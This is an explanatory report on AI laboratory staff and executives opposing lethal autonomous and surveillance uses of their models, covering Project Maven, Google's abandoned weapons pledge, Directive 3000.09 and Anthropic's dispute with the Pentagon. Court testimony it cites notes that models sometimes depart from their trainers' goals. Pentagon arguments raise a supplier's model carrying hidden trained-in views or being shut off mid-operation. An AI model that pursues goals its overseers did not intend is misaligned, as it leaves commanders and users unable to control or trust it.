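# Warnings by AI Laboratory Staff Against Using Their Systems in Lethal or Irreversible Decisions

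## What the staff object to and how the military buys AI

Since 2018, researchers and engineers at US AI companies have publicly objected to some military uses of the systems they build. They mainly warn that an AI system should not decide whom to kill, or take any other irreversible action, without a person in real control of the decision. In a February 2026 letter quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026), Google and OpenAI employees urged their executives to keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance and for "autonomously killing people without human oversight".

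The Pentagon is the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The employers are mostly frontier laboratories, companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and xAI. Their staff have different objections. Thousands of Google workers protested in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to analyse drone footage with AI, because they did not want Google in the business of war. The February 2026 letter makes a narrower demand, which leaves room for military work and concerns who or what makes the final decision.

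### The steps of an attack

To strike a vehicle, a military force has to find it, identify it (for example, as a missile launcher rather than a water tanker of about the same length), select it from other possible targets, approve the attack, carry it out, and assess its effects. Officers call this sequence the kill chain, and different kinds of AI are used at different steps.

An image classifier is a program that learns from labelled pictures to sort new ones into categories. It works at the first two steps of the chain, picking shapes out of drone footage and labelling them. It does not choose anything, but a wrong label carries over into the later steps until somebody questions it.

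A language model, the kind of system behind Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, can be used in nearly every step of a military strike without being connected to a weapon. It can summarise intelligence reports while analysts are still searching, rank candidate targets, draft the briefing a commander reads before approving, and summarise the damage reports afterwards. If it is connected to other software, it can also issue instructions, and there is then no technical barrier to it giving the order to fire. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who directed Project Maven, wrote in February 2026 that no such model "in its current form" belonged in a fully autonomous lethal weapon, as Bloomberg Government reported. Stronger models have been released since.

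A lethal autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. It doesn't need a language model; a small classifier and a guidance system aboard a drone can be enough. In *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande judge that nobody has yet fielded a drone that does everything from identification to strike on its own, though Russia's V2U comes closest.

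Unlike these weapons, decision support includes an approval step, in which a person formally decides on targets or actions that AI has ranked, summarised or proposed. Human control, in the sense the staff care about, means that a person with the time, information and authority to stop an attack decides whether it goes ahead. An officer who clears a machine-made list at a few seconds per name has the authority but not the time or information, so the software effectively chooses the targets even though the system is nominally decision support.

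Bondar and Mande want the United States to move faster on autonomy, but they reach a similar conclusion. They argue that the lethal decision is increasingly made in the software that merges sensor feeds, assigns targets and directs many drones at once, and that any such program should count as an autonomous weapon once it can select and engage targets without an operator. They also explain why armies want autonomy. One first-person-view drone strike in Ukraine takes three to six people, and each drone depends on a radio link that jamming can cut.

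### Why a strike needs a different standard of reliability

An irreversible decision, such as a strike or a nuclear launch, is one whose harm nobody can undo if it proves wrong. In most office uses of AI, people can fix mistakes later. If a model garbles a summary, for example, a reader may notice the next week, and fixing it is still useful.

A little arithmetic shows the difference. Let *p* be the chance that the software is wrong, *q* the chance that somebody catches the error in time, *c* the cost of fixing it and *L* the loss if nobody does. The expected loss from each decision is then

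*p* × (*q* × *c* + (1 − *q*) × *L*).

For the summary, *L* is small, and *q* keeps rising after the decision because someone can always check again. For the strike, *L* is people's lives, and *q* stops rising when the weapon lands. Suppose the software errs in one of every hundred strikes it proposes. Out of a thousand proposed strikes, about ten would hit the wrong target without review, but a reviewer who catches nine errors in ten would reduce that to about one. The software would have to be ten times more accurate to match that without the reviewer. A reviewer who approves everything would catch none of the errors, so the quality of human control matters as much as its presence.

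The calculation makes the machine look more reliable than it is because it treats errors as independent. A thousand copies of one model tend to fail in the same way on the same input, and an enemy who finds an input that causes failure can use it deliberately.

Holding fire can also be irreversible. A ship's crew that waits for an officer to confirm an incoming missile may lose the ship. So irreversibility alone does not settle who should decide. That also depends on how much harm a delay could cause and whether the target is a missile or a person, which is roughly the distinction US policy makes.

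### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023 as the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It sorts weapons by what the operator does:

- An autonomous weapon, once switched on, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.
- An operator-supervised weapon can do the same, but the operator can step in and halt it before the damage becomes unacceptable.
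- A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

The semi-autonomous category allows more automation than its name suggests. Software in such a weapon may identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, prioritize them and time the shot, as long as the operator chooses the target. The operator may choose a whole formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a particular model wherever it appears.

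Senior Pentagon leaders must normally approve a new autonomous weapon twice, once before formal development and again before fielding. Reviewers must verify, among other things, that the weapon keeps to the time and area its commander intended, that it stops or requests input if it cannot, and that lawyers have examined it. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles by firing at objects such as incoming missiles, as in the ship example above. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need.

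The directive ties the standard of reliability testing to "the potential consequences of an unintended engagement", which is the right principle for an irreversible act, but it gives no figure. Its glossary defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and leaves officials to decide what is acceptable.

The directive requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not mean that a person must approve each shot, though many people read it that way. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) says that human judgment here means involvement in how, when, where and why forces use a weapon, and does not require manual control of it. It also notes that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz,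 then the official in charge of the policy, said the same to Breaking Defense (2023) when the revised directive came out.

Suppose a commander sends twenty drones over a valley for two hours with orders to destroy any radar vehicle they find. The commander has chosen the place, the period and the kind of target. Because "any radar vehicle" is a class rather than a specific group, the drones are autonomous weapons and need the senior approvals. Once the drones are approved, the directive can allow them to hit a vehicle without anyone looking at it first. The Google and OpenAI letter asks the companies to refuse such uses, at least where the targets are people and nobody is overseeing the drones.

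The directive deliberately leaves open how much judgment is "appropriate". A 2018 US government paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, calls the word flexible and says the right level differs between weapons and situations. The Arms Control Association complained that the 2023 text again failed to clarify it. The directive also leaves out cyber weapons, unarmed platforms and any system that is not itself a weapon, so it may not cover a language model that ranks targets on a headquarters computer. It binds only the Pentagon. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, points out that the CIA, which has flown armed drones abroad, is exempt.

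There is a case for this looseness. Autonomous weapons could keep working where jamming has cut communications, and the US government has argued since 2018 that automated identification and engagement can hit military targets more accurately and harm fewer civilians. Requiring a person to approve every shot would give up those gains even where the machine performed better than a person. Whether and where it does must be tested, which makes the lack of a figure for acceptable error a more serious problem.

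The directive is also due to change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and ordered a review every year after that. The memorandum calls for "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command, but does not specify whether the senior reviews should remain. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine veteran, feared they might be dropped. In a letter published in part by DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he warned that weaker safeguards risked friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that an adversary might deliberately trigger such incidents in hastily fielded systems. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline. It has not slowed its plans in the meantime. Vincent's *Internal Pentagon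 memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reports that the new command is to reach initial capability by October 2027.

### The laboratories' agreements up to January 2026

The directive governs weapons. Until 2026, what a laboratory's model could do for the military depended largely on the contract and the supplier's usage policy. Most of the contracts were new. In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon signed with four frontier laboratories within about a month, for up to $200 million each. Platformer's *The authoritarian AI crisis has arrived* describes Anthropic as the first to run its models on the Pentagon's classified networks, where a developer may see little or nothing of how people use its models. Google's Gemini followed on GenAI.mil, a platform for ordinary staff work. *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* (Arroyo, 2025)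 reported that the platform handles sensitive but unclassified material. The plan to add xAI's Grok covered both classified and unclassified networks, according to Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*.

| Date | Laboratory | Agreement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Google | Decides not to renew its Project Maven contract after staff protest | Bloomberg Government |
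| June 2025 | OpenAI | Contract worth up to $200 million | Pentagon contract notice |
| July 2025 | Anthropic | Contract worth up to $200 million; models run on classified networks | Platformer |
| July 2025 | Google and xAI | Contracts worth up to $200 million each | Pentagon announcement |
| 9 December 2025 | Google | Gemini becomes the first model on GenAI.mil | Arroyo |
| January 2026 | xAI | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announces plans to put Grok on classified and unclassified networks | Annett and Giordano |

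### The memo of 9 January 2026

Hegseth then changed the terms in an AI strategy memo he signed on 9 January (Department of War, 2026). The memo calls for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" and orders the under secretary for acquisition to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July. Under that standard, the supplier sets no limits beyond the law. The deadline applied to Pentagon officials, but in effect a laboratory that wanted to sell to the military had to accept the clause or lose the business. Within weeks, Anthropic refused to allow unrestricted military use.

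Under the memo, a project called Agent Network is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The latest models should reach the forces within 30 days of public release, and a monthly Barrier Removal Board may waive any requirement that does not come from statute. On reliability, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", alignment being the degree to which a model does what its developers and users intend. That judgment is defensible for software that drafts documents, but Hegseth applied it to the whole department, with no separate standard for irreversible decisions.

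In defense of the clause, a senior Pentagon official told CNN that legality is the Pentagon's responsibility as the end user, Platformer reported, and Hegseth compared a supplier's restrictions to being told he could not fly a particular aircraft on a particular mission. Voters can remove a government but not a company's chief executive. A commander also has reason to fear a tool that its maker can withdraw during an operation. Defense One (2026) read the clause as holding AI to the same legal standard as any other use of force, not a higher one.

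Little law specifically addresses the use of AI in lethal decisions. The law of war forbids deliberate attacks on civilians, whether a person or a machine aims the weapon, so Platformer went too far in February 2026 when it argued that "all lawful use" permits almost anything because no statute addresses autonomous weapons. Congress has also required the Pentagon to report its autonomous weapons every year and to notify it of waivers and of changes to Directive 3000.09, but none of these requirements makes a person approve an attack. The closest thing to such a rule is the directive itself, which the Pentagon wrote and can rewrite. If it does, a laboratory that has accepted any lawful use has no ground in its contract to object.

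## Google's Project Maven protest and the fate of its weapons pledge

In June 2018, after its staff protested against Project Maven, Google published a list of uses for which it would not build AI. Google set these limits voluntarily, outside any contract, and the ban on weapons lasted six years and eight months.

### What Maven did with drone footage

By 2017, US drones were recording far more video than the military could watch. One camera system, Gorgon Stare, kept 21 analysts busy full-time on 15% of its video, according to Breaking Defense's *Google Helps Chinese Military, Why Not US?* (2018). Much of the work was counting cars or people on a screen and typing the totals into a spreadsheet, as Allen (2017) describes in an early account of the project.

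In April 2017 Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, set up a small team to automate the analysis of drone video. His founding memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), first called for software that could detect and classify objects in the video and alert an analyst, for use in the campaign against the Islamic State. The team began with 38 classes of object and hoped that one analyst would eventually do the work of two or three. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel leading the team, said in the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End* that "AI will not be selecting a target" any time soon.

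Maven's software was an image classifier. People labelled more than 150,000 images by hand to train the first versions, which developers then corrected on the advice of the analysts who used them. By December 2017 the software was helping analysts on real missions. UAS Vision reported that in its first field trial the software identified people, cars and types of building correctly about 60% of the time, and about 80% after a little over a week of updates.

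One label in five was still wrong. Such errors are tolerable while an analyst is looking at the same picture, which is partly why the Pentagon chose the task. Its outside advisers had advised starting with a problem where lives were not at stake and an occasional failure would not be a disaster. Allen admired the project but saw a limit to that reasoning. Counting cars is low-stakes work, but the same video can help establish whether a person is taking part in hostilities, and therefore whether forces may lawfully attack that person.

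### The staff letter and the decision not to renew

Google joined Maven in September 2017 on an 18-month contract and kept quiet about it. Emails published in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) show that Google's sales team expected $15 million at first and eventually $250 million a year. The team also saw Maven as a step towards JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth about $10 billion. Google worked through a partner, ECS Federal, under terms that barred either side from issuing a press release without the other's consent. Fei-Fei Li, then head scientist at Google Cloud, worried in the emails about what would happen if the media decided that Google was "secretly building AI weapons".

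Most staff outside the cloud division heard about the contract only in late February 2018, and the press reported it in March. Diane Greene, who ran the division, assured staff that the software would not fly drones or launch weapons. Google also said the software only flagged images for people to review.

The staff rejected this in a letter to chief executive Sundar Pichai, reprinted in Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project*. They wrote that Greene had ruled out only "a narrow set of direct applications", and that once the military had the technology, it could easily use it to help with the tasks Greene had excluded. Their objection applies to decision support as well as to autonomous weapons.

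The letter demanded that Google cancel Maven and that it write, publish and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology". It gave moral and commercial reasons, saying that users trusted Google and that the contract would damage the company's name and its ability to hire. The signers did not argue that the classifier made too many mistakes or ask for a person to approve each strike. They relied much less on their engineering knowledge than the staff who protested in 2026 did.

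Some of those who resigned came closer to the later argument, telling Gizmodo (2018) that people, not algorithms, should be responsible for sensitive and potentially lethal work. Others thought Google should do no military work at all, or had lost faith in how executives handled dissent.

The letter had more than 3,100 signatures when The New York Times reported it in April, and over 4,000 by June. At least a dozen people resigned. Stanford CIS's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract* records that more than 90 academics wrote in support and called for a treaty against autonomous weapons.

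Early in 2018, before the larger protest over Project Maven, nine engineers in Google's cloud division refused to build an "air gap", a feature that isolates one customer's data on its own hardware, because it would have helped Google win sensitive military contracts. Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018) reports that Google's top technical executive told them the feature would be postponed, and cites sources inside the company who called the boycott a catalyst for the larger protest.

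Bloomberg's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) reported that on 1 June Greene told the cloud staff that the contract would end in March 2019 and that there would be "no follow-on to Maven". The staff had asked Google to cancel the contract, but it did not. A week later, Google wrote that its cloud division "honors its contracts" and would work with the Pentagon to fulfil its remaining obligations.

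### What the 2018 principles barred and allowed

The policy the staff had asked for appeared on 7 June 2018 as the AI Principles. In it Google listed four kinds of AI application that it would not design or deploy:

- Technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm. Where there was a material risk, Google would go ahead only if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed it.
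- Weapons, and anything else whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or to "directly facilitate" their injury.
- Surveillance tools that collect or use information in breach of internationally accepted norms.
- Anything whose purpose conflicts with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

Directly below the list, Google said it would keep working with governments and the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

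The weapons clause was stricter in one way than the red lines that companies and staff defended in 2026. It made no exception for human control, so Google could not have built a missile's guidance system even if an officer approved every launch.

*Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) had some reason to call the pledge vague, because the wording left borderline cases unclear and Google would decide them itself. Maven's main purpose was to sort video, and it is debatable whether labelling a truck "directly" facilitates injury when an analyst and a commander stand between the label and the strike. The clause arguably did not cover interceptors that shoot down incoming missiles, since they injure nobody. Google also said it would consider whether it was supplying a general-purpose tool or a custom one, which favoured ordinary cloud services whoever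 the customer was.

Google's pledge was first tested within a year. In an email obtained by The Intercept (2019), Google's senior vice president Kent Walker told staff that another technology company would take over the Maven work and run some of it on Google's basic cloud computing service. Google's internal ethics review had approved the new company. Google had stopped writing the classifier and would now rent computers to the project. The principles permitted this, but it was hard to reconcile with the staff letter's statement that Google could not "outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties".

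In October 2018 Google dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract, saying this was partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its AI principles. It also lacked some of the security certifications the contract required.

### The defence officials' criticism

Work, who had left office by then, called Google's withdrawal dangerous and naive. He told a conference in June 2018 that teaching software to look for things on video was the "absolutely least objectionable thing" the Pentagon could have asked for. He said it might lead to a shot but might also save hundreds of soldiers or civilians from an attack, and that by refusing to help, the staff had created "an enormous moral hazard to themselves". He added that Google was opening an AI centre in Beijing, and that China's armed forces would use whatever it produced.

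General Joseph Dunford, the country's most senior officer, repeated the point about China in November. Speaking of companies that courted the Chinese market and then turned down the US military, he said, "We are the good guys," Breaking Defense (2018) reported. Dunford later told a Senate committee that industry's work in China directly benefited the Chinese military, according to ITPro's *Top US general accuses Google of working to ‘directly benefit’ Chinese military*. James Holmes, an Air Force general, was milder, saying that dissent "is part of being an American", but he feared that other companies would follow Google, according to Axios' *What we're reading*.

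Work's argument about saving lives is serious, because an analyst with better software may notice a child beside the target. The staff letter, written before these criticisms, did not address that possibility. The signers did answer the related argument that Microsoft and Amazon were taking part anyway, writing that this made the work no less risky for Google.

The complaint that the Pentagon was held to a harsher standard than Beijing applies more to Google than to the protesters. According to the Center for Public Integrity, Pichai told Congress in December 2018 that Google had experimented with a censored search service for China, Project Dragonfly, and had no plans to launch it. Google employees had campaigned against that project too.

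It is uncertain how much Google's withdrawal hurt the Pentagon. Bloomberg Government judged that it set back the military's efforts to develop AI. Maven continued without Google's engineers, however, and did not lack money. A Department of Defense budget document lists $221 million for the project in the 2020 fiscal year, about three times the cost Allen had given at the end of 2017.

### DeepMind's own promises

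When Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders reportedly made the sale conditional on Google never using their technology for military purposes or surveillance. The terms of the sale are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether this condition was ever legally binding, or for how long. If it was as broad as reported, it went further than Google's AI Principles, because it would also have ruled out the military training and recruitment work that Google explicitly said it would continue.

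In July 2018 DeepMind signed a narrower public pledge, organised by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. DeepMind's co-founders Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman also signed as individuals. The pledge does not cover decision support, such as a model that proposes targets when an officer approves each one. But the word "support" covers more than building autonomous weapons, and could include knowingly supplying a model for someone else's.

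Such promises were easier to keep while DeepMind was a research group at some distance from Google's sales staff. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI team, and went on to sell the combined laboratory's Gemini models through its cloud.

### Project Nimbus and the dismissals of 2024

The next big dispute was over Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract from 2021 under which Google and Amazon supply cloud services to the Israeli government. Four months before signing, Google officials warned that the company's services might be linked to "the facilitation of human rights violations", according to New York Times reporting relayed by Newsio (2025). In public, Google said that the contract was not aimed at military work relevant to weapons or intelligence.

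That answer was hard for staff to check. Maven had been a custom product, and the engineers who built it knew roughly what it did. With Nimbus, Google supplied computing and general tools, and the customer decided what to run on them.

On 16 April 2024, employees held sit-ins at Google offices in New York and California, including in the office of the head of Google Cloud. Google dismissed 28 people the next day and, by the organisers' count, about 50 in all. Google said that they had disrupted work and blocked colleagues; the organisers said that some of those dismissed had only been standing nearby. Occupying an executive's office differs from signing a petition, and an employer can punish it without punishing the opinion behind it. Still, Google had handled dissent differently in 2018, when Greene held staff sessions at which both supporters and opponents of Maven spoke.

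On 16 May, a month after the dismissals, about 200 people at DeepMind signed a letter urging Google to drop its military contracts. The letter named no particular military but linked to a report on one of Google's cloud contracts, according to GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind*. The letter became public only in August, when Time magazine reported on it. Google kept the contracts. In September, Google restricted discussion of military conflicts and international relations on Memegen, an internal forum, Newsio reports.

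### The removal of the weapons and surveillance bans

On 4 February 2025 Google replaced the 2018 principles and dropped the entire list of applications it had said it would not pursue. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president, announced the new principles in a Google blog post, *Responsible AI*, which mentions neither weapons nor surveillance.

The post gives two main reasons. The first is that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology that billions of people use, and governments and international bodies had published their own standards. The second is the global competition for leadership in AI. The post argues that democracies should lead, and that companies that share their values should work with governments to build AI that "supports national security".

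The first reason explains why Google might rewrite its principles, but it is a weak reason to drop a ban on weapons, because wider use of chatbots does not make such a ban outdated. The second is a serious argument, close to the one Work and Dunford made in 2018. If the US military is going to use AI against rivals who also have it, a democracy's companies should arguably help it have the best. Someone can accept that and still want a company to refuse particular uses, and the post does not explain why Google had to drop the bans entirely.

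Parts of the old list survived as general tests. Google would stay consistent with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights", and would assess whether a project's benefits substantially outweighed its risks. A lethal autonomous weapon could pass both tests if Google thought it lawful and useful enough. The pledge that Hassabis signed in 2018 includes no such weighing of benefits against risks, and a change in company policy could not release him from it. Alex Turner's *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, published in July 2026, recounts Hassabis insisting that Google's AI principles "haven't changed", which may be true of the two general tests but is not true of the list.

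The Alphabet Workers Union's *Statement from AWU-CWA Regarding Google Abandoning Its AI Ethics* (2025) quotes Parul Koul, a Google engineer and the union's president, complaining that the company made the decision "without input from its employees or the broader public". Tracy Pizzo Frey, who had spent five years putting the 2018 principles into practice at Google Cloud, wrote that "the last bastion is gone", VentureBeat reported. Human Rights Watch (2025) concluded that voluntary guidelines cannot replace law, though it granted that the principles had at least given workers something to cite when they objected.

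### Why the protest worked and why its result did not last

Roughly 5% of Google's full-time staff signed the Maven letter, and about 5% of DeepMind's staff signed the 2024 letter. Only the Maven letter ended a contract, so the share of staff who signed does not explain the different outcomes.

The 2018 signers had more leverage because Maven depended on Google engineers, who were building a product for military analysts and working with them to improve it each month. Google was also competing to hire such engineers, and a dozen resignations suggested that more might follow. Even then, their leverage was limited. Bloomberg pointed out that the air gap was not very difficult technically and that Google could easily have found others to build it. The refusal to build it probably mattered more as an example than for the work it stopped.

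Google's management also made mistakes that turned a dispute about drones into one about honesty. Greene had told staff that the contract was worth $9 million, well below the $15 million in the leaked emails, and admitted in June that she "did not always have accurate information". Tyler Breisacher, a developer who resigned in April, thought that managers had not expected the project to be controversial. The concession was easy to make because Google could let the contract expire rather than break it, although it gave up the growth that its sales team had hoped for.

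Most of these conditions had gone by 2025. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Beatrice Nolan, 2026) cites an interview with Laura Nolan, a former employee who had resigned over Maven. She said that Google had learned from the episode and closed many of the mailing lists, along with the internal social network, that staff had used to organise. Layoffs had made people more cautious, and companies now hoped that AI might replace some engineers. Outsiders cannot measure how much each of these changes mattered, but they all made it harder for staff to protest.

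Google's business with the Pentagon had also changed. According to The Next Web, Google won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract, the successor to JEDI, and then supplied Gemini to the department's three million personnel. Because Gemini is a general-purpose model, Google can supply it to the military without a dedicated team, like Maven's, whose members could refuse to build it. Engineers who improve Gemini for office workers also improve it for the military. By spring 2026, Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose.

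In 2018, the staff asked for a policy that Google would write, publish and enforce itself, and Google adopted a version of one. Neither the staff's letter nor Google's principles gave anyone outside the company a say in how to interpret the policy or when to drop it, so Google could remove the bans in February 2025 with a blog post.

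## Anthropic's refusal to allow unrestricted military use

Google could drop its weapons pledge on its own because the pledge was only company policy. Anthropic had written its limits into the terms on which the Pentagon used its model, Claude, so both sides had to agree to any change. When the Pentagon asked for changes in the autumn of 2025, Anthropic's leaders gave up most of the limits but kept two. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, defended those two in a public statement on 26 February 2026. This time the warning came from the head of a laboratory, and staff at other laboratories took it up.

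### Amodei's two red lines

In *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the undisputed course of Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 on terms looser than Anthropic's commercial ones. These terms let the agencies analyse foreign intelligence and run offensive cyber operations, but had always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. During discussions about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, Pentagon officials asked Anthropic to accept all lawful uses instead. From December to early March, Amodei traded emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering.

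In the statement Anthropic published, Amodei gave a separate reason for each red line. He considered mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and a powerful model can assemble them into a full picture of anyone's life. He argued that where this is legal, it is only because the law has not caught up. In his emails to Michael, he also raised a technical concern, that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. A more reliable model would remove that concern but make the surveillance more complete, so only a change in the law could meet his main objection.

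His objection to fully autonomous weapons was mainly technical. He wrote that "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", and that Anthropic would not knowingly endanger American troops or civilians. He also thought that without oversight and guardrails that did not yet exist, such weapons could not be relied on to show the judgment of trained soldiers. But he called the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy, and said that fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense".

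A model reliable enough for the job, with working safeguards around it, would therefore satisfy Amodei. He did not say what error rate would be low enough, who would measure it, or whether Anthropic or the Pentagon would decide when these conditions had been met. Directive 3000.09 has the same gap. Amodei offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make the systems more reliable, but said officials had not accepted. He also offered to keep supplying Claude for everything else, and to help with the switch if the Pentagon preferred another company.

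The restriction on weapons is therefore provisional, and the question reopens with every stronger model. Anthropic announced one, Mythos, less than six weeks later. The statement does not support the view that no machine should ever choose whom to kill, however accurate it becomes.

### What Anthropic's staff said in court

Some of Anthropic's senior staff repeated the warning under oath when the dispute reached court. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, declared that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake would be. He said that models sometimes depart from the goals of the people who trained them, and that the danger grows when they act with little supervision. He also objected on moral grounds, saying that dropping the limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded".

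Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public-sector business, said the company's limits on Pentagon use existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of blocking a forbidden use. Because it could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude, it probably would not have known if an officer had crossed either red line on a classified network.

Kaplan and Ramasamy spoke for the company in its own lawsuit, so their evidence does not show what other employees thought or whether some oppose military work altogether. The news site The Information published a leaked memo that Amodei had sent to staff on 27 February. In it, he wrote that the government disfavoured Anthropic for supporting AI regulation, for not supporting President Trump and for holding to its red lines. Employees of Google and OpenAI filed their own court briefs in support of Anthropic.

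### The ultimatum and the designation

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy. By Heck's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but added that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which bars a supplier from defence work on security grounds, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

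Amodei said in his statement that these threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as essential. He also wrote that the government had never before applied the label to an American company.

Trump acted before the deadline. At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February he posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and went further, forbidding any company that did business with the military to conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal, and that week the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products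 removed from Pentagon systems within 180 days.

### The Pentagon's case

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". In a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, made the constitutional argument that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the Pentagon, not to a technology company. If Amodei, whom voters cannot remove, can forbid one lawful use because he thinks the law is outdated, another chief executive can forbid a different one for worse reasons.

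Michael declared that at a meeting on 4 December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to seek an exception to a red line. If a hundred drones were approaching a base and the quickest defence would break Anthropic's terms, an officer with two minutes to act would not have time to call San Francisco. A commander who might have to make that call would be right not to build a defence around Claude.

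The Pentagon also considered the limits unnecessary because the law of war already forbids attacks on civilians and officials had no plans for either of the barred uses, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. On this view, the limits would only give Anthropic grounds to dispute any operation that came close to breaching them.

Michael's last argument was that a supplier with strong views about war could train them into its next model, and the Pentagon might discover this in the middle of a battle. Nobody can fully inspect a language model, and its developer decides how to train each new version. Unlike a missile maker, whose opinions do not affect where the missile goes, Anthropic deliberately trains Claude to behave according to certain values.

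### The replies

Amodei had already conceded in writing that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that it was free to choose other contractors. Refusing to sell a product for one purpose is not a veto while the customer can buy it elsewhere, and Hegseth himself had said there were many other suppliers. But if every frontier laboratory kept the same red lines, as the Google and OpenAI employees were urging their executives to do, the laboratories together could deny the military a capability. The Defense Production Act gives an elected government a lawful way to contest such a refusal, and Hegseth chose not to use it.

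Lin read Michael's own account of the telephone call as describing an offer by Anthropic to make exceptions, and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage terms. Still, a real-time call is a bad way to grant an exception in combat. The two sides could have written exceptions for urgent cases into the contract in advance, starting with defence against incoming drones and missiles, which Directive 3000.09 already treats more leniently.

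The argument from existing law is weaker, because the Pentagon can rewrite the directive that comes closest to requiring a person's approval. If officials had no plans for autonomous killing or domestic surveillance, they would have lost little by accepting the two limits. Without a written commitment, the next secretary could change those intentions.

Ramasamy's evidence showed that Anthropic could not switch Claude off in the middle of a battle. Once the Pentagon has installed a copy, Anthropic cannot reach, alter or stop it, and the copy does not change by itself. To replace it, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test before anyone uses it. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael had warned of a shutdown during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk from new versions.

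That narrower risk is real, because tests cover only a sample of the situations in which a model will be used. But every frontier model carries it, and the government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its rivals. The risk is a good reason to test all of them more thoroughly. To single out Anthropic, the government had to argue that the company was less trustworthy than the others, and its evidence was largely Anthropic's refusals, questions and public statements.

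### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two laws that different courts oversee. The laws are similar but define a supply-chain risk differently.

| | Section 3252, from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" it |
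| Court | Northern District of California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
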